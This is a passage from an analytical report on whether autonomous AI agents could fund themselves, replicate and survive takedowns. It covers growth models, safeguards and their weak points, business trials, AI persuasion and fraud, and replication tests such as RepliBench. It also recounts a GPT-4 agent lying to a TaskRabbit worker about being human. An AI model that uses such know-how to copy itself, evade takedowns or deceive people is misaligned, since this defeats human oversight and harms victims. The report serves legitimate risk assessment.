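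The inputs in this example are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. It rises to about 1,714 if the agents duplicate some of each other's work. If the drawbacks of coordination eventually outweigh its benefits, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger population is no easier to detect, though they acknowledge that the loss fraction might rise with size.

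Agents that earn their living can each earn less as they multiply, because copies that sell the same service compete for the same customers. The essay about the $40 web page imagines thousands of descendants bidding against one another until their margins almost vanish. In the simple model with pooled savings and a 45-day life, growth stops once crowding cuts the surplus from $2 a day to $1.33. Demand could therefore limit the population of honest agents, while agents that steal computing power might first have to pass a minimum population. A lineage that both earned money and stole computing power could use its earnings to pay for enough copies to pass that minimum.

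### What safeguards change

In the simple model, the number of offspring depends only on sL/K, so halving the surplus, halving a copy's average life or doubling the cost of a new copy would each cut the pooled figure from 1.5 offspring to 0.75. Defenders can therefore choose whichever change is cheapest or least troublesome for legitimate customers.

Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power, adding costs to fully automated participation, and checking whether a user is human. These and other safeguards act on different parts of the model:

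| Kind of safeguard | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Charges on automated activity, or limits on paid work | Lowers the surplus, s |
| Identity or human checks when an account opens | Raises the cost of a new copy, K |
| Monitoring and repeated checks during service | Shortens a copy's life, L |
| Freezing a wallet | Removes savings and stops payments |
| Joint action by several companies | Makes takedowns arrive together |
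| Caps on copies or total spending | Limits the size of the population |

Caps differ from the rest because the organisation that deploys the agent has to set them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on population, resources and cumulative spending, but places rogue replication at the edge of what a deploying organisation can control. A spending limit on a company's account does not restrict money the agent holds elsewhere.

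The model also assumes that takedowns are independent, so losing one copy doesn't change the chance of losing another. This assumption fails when copies share a supplier. Suppose a hundred copies have an average life of 45 days and pool their savings. If takedowns are independent, the population loses about two copies a day and starts three or more. If all hundred instead rent from one host, which removes every copy at once after an average of 45 days, each copy has the same average life, but the first removal ends the whole lineage.

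Using two hosts helps less than one might expect. If each sweep removes half the copies, and the survivors then spread evenly across both hosts again, the typical doubling time is about nine months instead of two. A small population might also lose both hosts before it could spread out. Sweeps would especially hurt the collaborating agents that Crawley and Tanaka describe, because a sweep that cut a population from 600 to 400 would leave it below the threshold of 463, and ordinary losses could then wipe it out.

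Copies can depend on the same supplier even when they run in different places. Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated a fleet that bought all its servers through one marketplace, so an outage there would have stopped every new purchase. The servers also took software updates from a single source, so one change could have altered or disabled them all. An agent's copies may also share a model provider, a stablecoin or a line of business. Because one shared failure can stop many copies at once, average takedown rates understate the risk to the whole lineage.

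### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some of these quantities, but usually one at a time. They have tested agents on paid work and tracked the falling price of inference, but Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures revenue and operating costs together. Separate figures are of limited use because the surplus is revenue minus operating costs. Masumori and colleagues came closer to measuring both. Their agents faced real bills and tried to earn real money, but people helped them without pay, which makes the agents' costs look too low.

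The technical side of copying is better documented. In one test by Air and colleagues, an open-weight model produced three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Each copy ran on a single data-centre GPU. For an agent that must save for 30 days to afford a copy, an hour of copying adds little delay. The main constraint is K, which includes rent and the cost of getting past account checks. Server rents are public, but the typical cost of opening accounts without a human sponsor is much harder to establish.

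There is also little evidence on how agents collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their model to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Three group sizes are too few to predict what thousands of agents would do, and the test did not require the agents to start new ones.

How long a copy would last against people trying to remove it is the least certain quantity. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation, copies last until their rent runs out, and Air and colleagues stopped their experiment themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a laboratory test closer to real removal, in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to reclaim resources. This kind of test can show whether an agent responds to losses by making copies, but it can't provide a realistic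 value for L, because a real host could learn from the first copy it found and search for the others.

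## Can an AI agent earn more than it costs to run?

AI agents can already earn money, but most recent trials show a loss when all costs are included. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent spends $75 a day on inference, so it must earn about $2,250 a month to cover that alone. Many trials also understate costs because people restock the agent's shelves or open its bank account without charging for their time.

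### Freelance work

Online freelancing looks like a natural trade for an agent, since clients send files and get files back. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work agents can do, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files, then three people compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, from architecture to audio editing, and the median one took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

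In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Agents handed in corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and in one case eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. They did better at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

The best score has since risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5, but US export controls had by then interrupted the test after 218 projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

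Qu and colleagues cite the index as an example of agents completing projects on Upwork, but no client hired these agents or paid them. A rough calculation shows what they might have earned. The professionals' prices average about $600 a project. Suppose a client pays that price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest:

| Agent | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
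|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

The researchers set the limits high enough that most attempts would finish below them, so the agents cost less to run than the last column shows. But the income figures are probably too high as well. Manus succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only 1.2 percent of their total value, because it mostly completed cheap ones. If Fable 5's successes were skewed in the same way, it would earn about $45 per attempt on average.

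Like a human freelancer, an agent could choose which jobs to bid on. If it spent $150 on each $600 project, it would break even by succeeding one time in four, and choosing its jobs well could make it profitable. It would also need to recognise bad work before a client did. The Center for AI Safety tested something close to this by building an automated judge. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent, so clients would have rejected about two-thirds or more of what it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was crude and misshapen. Work like that would soon lead to refunds and bad ratings.

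The index also doesn't test whether an agent can sell its services. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, and every agent started with a complete brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two other tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job.

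An agent looking for clients today would enter a market that other AI tools have already changed. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to it fell by about 7 percent. Profiles, education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of whom clients hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. An agent's lack of a career history would therefore count against it less, but it would have to compete harder on price.

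The small, simple jobs that an inexperienced agent could win most easily are disappearing fastest. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. Upwork's managers said AI was clearly hurting contracts of $500 or less. Clients who once paid someone to translate a document can now ask a chatbot. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. But Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT require expert experience.

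### Running a business

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, has run the longest series of trials of agents managing businesses. The series began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine over a long period. IntuitionLabs reports that in early results the best models made thousands of simulated dollars on average, while a human made $844. The same model could do well in one run and fail badly in another, especially once it had a long history to keep track of.

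In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also offered a staff discount, although almost all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

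Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the companies switched to newer models and added better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money before placing an order. Making it follow procedures helped most. It had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, so its prices went up and its promises became more realistic.

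Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved customers' requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

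Claudius still depended heavily on people to deliver goods, stock shelves, approve every purchase and rescue it from bad deals. A profit on snacks and T-shirts would be a surplus only if it exceeded those people's wages and the cost of inference. The customers were also mostly Anthropic employees, who enjoyed the experiment. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters who took over as customers of another such machine talked it into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

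Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, is more confident about vending machines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him on the original machine: "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He offered no financial accounts to support this, and his company builds the systems. He also said that agents do worse as a business gets more complicated, and the results at Andon Labs' larger shops support this.

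One of them is Andon Market in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that its agent, Luna, started with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* both reported in September 2026 that the shop was losing money, though Schäfer found its employees content. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay whether or not Luna succeeds.

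A Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April. By 12 May it had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained most of the gap. Six months later, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's inference cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing for coffee, rent or baristas.

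Physical shops are a hard test for software, and an agent trying to support itself would more likely sell something online. Andon Labs' newest trial comes closer to that. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

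Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so these results don't show that the businesses would have failed eventually. The rules also barred agents from contacting strangers to offer their services, which is how a website-repair agent would find customers. But Andon Labs gave them bank accounts and payment services that an agent without a sponsor would struggle to get.

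### Publishing and trading

Publishing needs no staff and little contact with customers. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, or roughly ten cents a post, from a platform that pays writers. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain conditions. An agent that ran it around the clock would spend $168 a week and have $32 left for everything else. If the agent cost $75 a day to run, it would lose more than $300 a week. Even the $32 surplus would depend on one platform continuing to pay for large numbers of machine-written posts.

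An agent that trades doesn't need customers, and Qu and colleagues note that people have begun to let agents built with OpenClaw trade for them. But trading income depends on how much money the agent has to invest. To cover $75 a day in inference with a return of 10 percent a year, an agent would need about $270,000. With $10,000, it would need a return of about 270 percent a year, and it could easily lose everything by taking the risks needed to get it.

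A trading profit is also hard to tell from luck. Suppose an agent beats a simple strategy of buying and holding by an average of μ percent a year, and that this margin varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ. After T years, the uncertainty in the measured average (its standard error) is σ/√T. A common rule of thumb asks for an average at least twice that size, which requires

T = (2σ/μ)²

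An agent that really does beat the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would typically need 16 years to meet this standard. A live trial of a few weeks can show whether an agent places sensible orders and keeps to its limits, but it gives almost no evidence about the agent's skill.

The more agents people try at once, the more impressive the best result will look. If 64 agents with no skill each have an even chance of making money in any month, on average one of them will profit six months in a row. Its owner might honestly publish that record while the other 63 owners say nothing. To test agents fairly, researchers would have to name them all in advance, report every result, and compare each with the return from holding the same assets.

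### Agents built to fund themselves

Some developers have tried to build agents that earn the money they spend. Conway Research's *Automaton*, Sigil Wen's project from February 2026, is billed as the first AI that can earn its own existence. Each agent creates its own wallet. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. If the balance keeps falling, it looks for any source of revenue. A successful agent can start a child agent and fund its wallet.

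This describes how the software is meant to work and isn't a record of what anyone paid it. An agent that keeps running isn't necessarily covering its costs either, because its creator can add money with a built-in command. The agents run on Conway Cloud, which the same organisation operates. Wen has said he bought more servers because it was expanding, which suggests that somebody is paying to run agents there. But the money could be coming from the agents' creators instead of their customers.

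Payments on a blockchain are public, so anyone who knows an agent's wallet address can see how much came in and when. But the ledger doesn't show who owns the sending wallet, so a gift from the creator can look like a customer's payment. Two agents could also appear busy by paying each other back and forth, without either earning anything from outside. An investigator would need to match payments with completed work and find out who ordered it.

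It would also be worth checking what the agent sold, because an agent that covered its costs for a month by cheating customers might not be able to do so for a year. Automaton's rules forbid spam and deception and tell the agent to accept death rather than cause harm. COAI Research's *Position*, a critique of Automaton, argues that an agent has the strongest reason to interpret such rules in its own favor when it is about to run out of money. It doesn't test whether Automaton's agents do this, and it says current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

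Spore.fun's agents issue their own cryptocurrency and reproduce when its market value gets high enough. An agent can pay its bills by selling some of its tokens, but this income may be less reliable than payment for work that customers need repeatedly, such as website repairs. Buyers who hope to resell a token at a higher price may stop buying as soon as interest fades. Accounts for such an agent should list token sales separately from payments for work and leave out the value of unsold tokens.

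### Finding demand and keeping to a plan

Besides writing code and placing orders, an agent has to work out what people will pay for, change its approach when something stops working, and keep track of what it is doing for weeks at a time. Many of the losses in these trials have little to do with the ability to write code or place orders.

Claudius was better at finding goods than at judging demand. When someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But it kept selling $3 cans of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. It did act on a customer's suggestion to take advance orders for special items, and set up a service for them.

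Weak memory explains some of the waste. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore reports that Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context. Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could process.

Keeping written records helps only if the agent consults them and they are correct. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, took dozens of orders at once from journalists before a conference, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before.

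The length of the well-defined tasks that models can complete is growing quickly. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR calls this length a model's time horizon and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the time horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months.

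METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, and the 27-hour tasks have answers that someone can check. A shop manager, by contrast, may not find out for weeks whether a decision was right. In freelance work, too, a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A longer time horizon should help an agent stay on course, but it doesn't measure how well the agent will choose what to sell.

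There is less evidence about how agents cope when a platform changes its rules. In Andon Labs' online trial, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept some websites' terms of service, which limited what it could do even without a rule change. The blog-writing agent would lose all its income if its platform stopped paying for machine-written posts. It would then have to find another trade and win its first customers before its savings ran out. A useful trial would cut off an agent's main source of income halfway through to test whether it could find another.

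### When everyone's costs fall

The strongest reason to expect profitable agents is that inference keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. An agent's total bill may fall more slowly, because many agents need the most capable model available and the newest models are often expensive. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had three times the spending limit of the other two models because its tokens cost more.

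Competitors benefit from the same price cuts. In the earlier example, the agent charges $40 for a web page, spends $30 on inference and keeps $10. If inference became 13 times cheaper and the page still sold for $40, the agent would keep almost $38. But if rivals brought the price down in proportion, it would charge about $3.08, spend $2.31 and keep 77 cents. It would then have to sell 13 times as many pages to make the same $10, while its server and payment fees might cost as much as before.

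The Upwork figures suggest that some of this is already happening. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, while the average value per contract fell by 13 percent, so total spending on this work grew by about 65 percent. But income from basic work with AI tools fell by 28 percent. On Fiverr, a rival platform, 76 percent of freelancers already use such tools.

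An agent without a sponsor has one advantage over these competitors, because no owner expects a profit from it. It could charge just enough to cover its costs, a price that would leave a freelancer with nothing to live on. But a person with an AI tool can speak to a client, sign a contract and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients while charging 20 percent more an hour. Clients were probably paying for the consultant's judgement, which cheaper inference had not made less valuable.

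Cheaper inference would help an agent most in work where human wages still set the price. Agents can't yet do most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index well enough, so people's wages still determine the going rate for them. The first agents able to do one kind of project reliably could charge close to that rate and keep most of it. This advantage would last only until other people used the same model to offer the same service, so an agent might need to keep moving to new kinds of work. A small reserve of money could cover its running costs during each move, and would last longer as inference got cheaper.

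### What would settle the question

Showing that an AI agent can earn more than it costs to run would require a trial in which agents make an audited profit for months without human help. Andon Labs' 77-hour trial could be a starting point, but a longer one would need stricter accounts. Each agent would begin with a fixed sum and receive nothing more from its creators. Its costs would include inference at the normal price, servers, fees, refunds and any tax it owed. If a person opened an account or fixed a fault, the auditors would record the time and charge the agent for it. They would not count payments from anyone connected with the project, and would check that the remaining customers had received what they paid for.

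The length of the trial would depend on how much profits vary. Suppose an agent's monthly profit averages $60, or $2 a day, with a standard deviation of $150. By the same rule as for trading, a single agent would need about 25 months to show that its profit was more than luck. Five agents could do it in five months if their results were independent, so they should work in different trades and not compete for the same customers. The organisers would also have to publish the results of every agent, including any that ran out of money in the first week.

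## What persuasion adds: customers, helpers, donors and victims

An agent that can build a product still has to find someone to pay for it, and several of the agents in Andon Labs' trials never did. Better persuasion might help an agent win customers and donations, recruit people for tasks that software can't do, and take money by deception. All of these depend on how well the agent argues and whether it has an audience, which researchers have studied separately.

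### How persuasive AI is once a conversation starts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

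The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
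| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' improvement was small enough to be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

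The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After talking for about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's 1,528 conversations therefore raised about £325 in extra donations, and the canvassers' 1,019 raised about £67.

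### What a conversation is worth

An extra 21 pence would easily cover the cost of inference. If Claude's replies were as long as the AI's in the policy discussions, five would total about 2,000 tokens. At the price Bollinger and colleagues assume, those tokens would cost three cents, not counting the text the model reads.

Participants' time was much more expensive. The researchers paid them about £12 an hour, so ten minutes cost £2, more than nine times what Claude's persuasion raised. Participants were also giving away money they had just received, and the recipient was a well-known charity. An agent asking strangers to support it would have neither advantage. It might do better by raising money for charities on commission, but a charity could run the same model itself.

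The effects of persuasion can fade within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Fading matters less to an agent selling a one-off website repair, because its customer has to stay convinced only until the payment is final, than to an agent that relies on subscriptions or regular gifts and has to give people a reason to keep paying.

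### Getting people into the conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for everyday tasks. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight more weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

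The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more opportunities. But limited exposure can't be the whole explanation, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion.

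Users who got the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they used it about as much as everyone else during the study.

These results are more discouraging for a company that wants to influence an election secretly than for an agent that needs money. A seller or fundraiser doesn't have to hide what it wants, so it can use the open conversation that worked, but nobody pays strangers to talk to it. Covert persuasion would suit it badly because it would first need a chatbot that many people already use, and an agent with that many users could charge them instead.

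An agent also doesn't need to persuade most of the people it talks to. One generous donor could keep it running for years, whereas an election campaign has to persuade thousands of voters.

### Truth Terminal's donor and followers

Truth Terminal found such a donor. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released the bot on X in 2024 to post crude jokes and thoughts about existence. The journalist Burt Helm reports that it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it. In July 2024 Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin, enough for almost two years of inference at $75 a day. CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement* reports that Andreessen called the money an unconditional research grant.

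The bot also told Andreessen that it might launch a cryptocurrency token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy, which would be a way to turn attention into money. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI agent funded by Marc Andreessen adopts its own memecoin*, users then started seeking conversations with it in the hope of qualifying.

Somebody else created the token that made Truth Terminal famous, a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT. The bot endorsed the new token about three months after Andreessen's gift, and its market value (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens) soon passed $150 million. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put it at just under $300 million about a week after the endorsement, when the bot's wallet held more than $500,000. IQ.wiki, a less reliable source, reports that GOAT later exceeded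 $400 million and the bot's holdings $832,000. On those figures, the bot held about 0.2 percent of the value its endorsement helped create.

Truth Terminal didn't control even that share by itself. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey admitted the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as saying he managed its wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Truth Terminal was therefore closer to what Qu and colleagues call a Level 1 agent, which its owner can end at will, than to a self-funding one.

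Other agents might struggle to repeat this success, because a bot asking for money would be much less interesting once many others had done it. Andreessen was funding a strange and original experiment, and traders were excited by the idea of an AI with its own cryptocurrency.

### Hiring people

An agent can also pay people to help it. The best-known example comes from tests for OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). An early GPT-4 agent needed someone to deal with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from software, and misled a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

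The agent had far more help than most retellings suggest. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that researchers gave the agent a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and told it to hire someone. A researcher also operated the web browser for it. When the agent got stuck and planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker again.

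The worker solved one puzzle and then jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The agent reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the next puzzle too, but it had expired by then, and the researcher ended the test. The worker had done the original job for ordinary pay before the agent said anything false about being human.

In February 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened so that AI agents could hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks listed there two weeks later, at a median price of $25. About a third had been posted through software connections instead of the website. People can use those connections too, but some of the posting looked automated. One account listed 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart.

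Few of the tasks led to paid work. The paper's conflicting figures suggest that customers had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 percent of the 12,049 places for workers. As a test, one of the researchers applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. WIRED's Reece Rogers also earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

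Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI tools, relays a harsher verdict from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A researcher who downloaded RentAHuman's data in February found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that every profile showed zero bookings. A few weeks after the launch, Futurism found that some jobs seemed to be taking place, mostly holding signs in public. One man in Tokyo held a sign saying an AI had hired him to hold it. By December the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page didn't give the number of completed jobs.

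Agents can post jobs for people, but there is little evidence that they do so often or successfully. Many of these agents probably aren't independent, since JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer.

Even a few helpers could matter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car or meeting someone, and that a chain of delegated tasks makes it unclear who is responsible. A worker may see only a harmless-looking errand. Some of the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar studied involved impersonation and fraudulent accounts. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks and were wrong about only one, so the site could have caught many of them with little effort, at least until the people posting them adapted.

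The most useful helper would be someone who could sign a lease or hold a bank account for the agent. Andon Labs has this role for Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop. But a person who holds an agent's account can keep the money or close the account, and a court can order them to do either. An agent that relied on one such helper would still depend on a sponsor, just a different one.

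### Money from deception

The evidence on fraud is stronger, but it covers only part of the crime. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university. AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated personalised AI-written examples as somewhat more realistic than conventional phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77). These ratings are weaker evidence than the university study because people may not act on an email they find realistic.

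AI also does well in longer deceptions. In romance-baiting scams, criminals build a relationship with a victim over weeks or months and steer them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) explains that these operations depend on trafficked or coerced workers, each handling dozens of conversations at once. In its experiment, participants trusted an AI partner more than human ones, and 46 percent complied with the AI's request, compared with 18 percent for the human partners. Sending savings to a stranger is a much bigger step than complying with a request in a study, but an AI that builds trust this well could replace much of the labour these scams need.

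Hackenburg and colleagues' policy discussions help explain why deception can work. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An agent that exaggerates what it sells might therefore face no consequences until the customer sees the result.

None of these studies measured what a scam would earn after costs. A fraudster has to receive the money and keep it, which the fraud controls of banks and payment companies are meant to prevent. Criminal groups already have ways around these controls, so AI persuasion is probably worth more to them at present than to an agent working alone.

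### Why more copies won't bring in proportionally more money

Unlike a human canvasser, who talks to one person at a time, an agent can hold as many conversations at once as it can pay for. But the number of people it can talk to doesn't grow, and each still has to give up ten or fifteen minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them. Reaching more people may therefore matter more than making a better argument. Messaging services and social networks limit an AI's reach by checking who opens an account. Rules requiring an AI to identify itself might help less, since the research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

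Deception also leads to complaints, which could shorten a copy's life. In the simple growth model with pooled savings, an honest copy that had a surplus of $2 a day and lasted 45 days paid for 1.5 new copies at $60 each. If fraud tripled the surplus to $6 a day, a copy would have to last more than 15 days to fund more new copies than an honest one, and the population would shrink if the average fell below 10 days. Nobody has measured how quickly complaints would get such a copy shut down. Victims' reports could also expose many copies at once if the copies all used the same story or payment account.

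Competitors can use the same models and often have other advantages. A charity has a name that donors recognise, and an established web designer has past customers who will vouch for the work.

Customers can also persuade the agent. The people who talked the vending agents into discounts and free stock typed their own messages. A customer who had a model like Claude haggle for them could send longer and better arguments at almost no cost.

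## Can an AI agent copy itself and keep the copies running?

An agent needs a working copy on another machine to survive the takedown of its server, however much money it has. To copy itself along with its weights, it has to get access to another machine, move the model and harness there, get inference running and start the new agent. The copy then has to stay online long enough to make copies of its own. Researchers first tested these steps one at a time and now test several in a row, but in all the main experiments they have made at least one step easier than it would be outside a laboratory.

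### Testing the steps separately

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining a model's weights, acquiring money or compute, deploying onto new machines, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control. Twenty families of tasks cover these domains. In one, an agent signs up for a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it installs a copy of itself on a different machine, and the copy must do the same.

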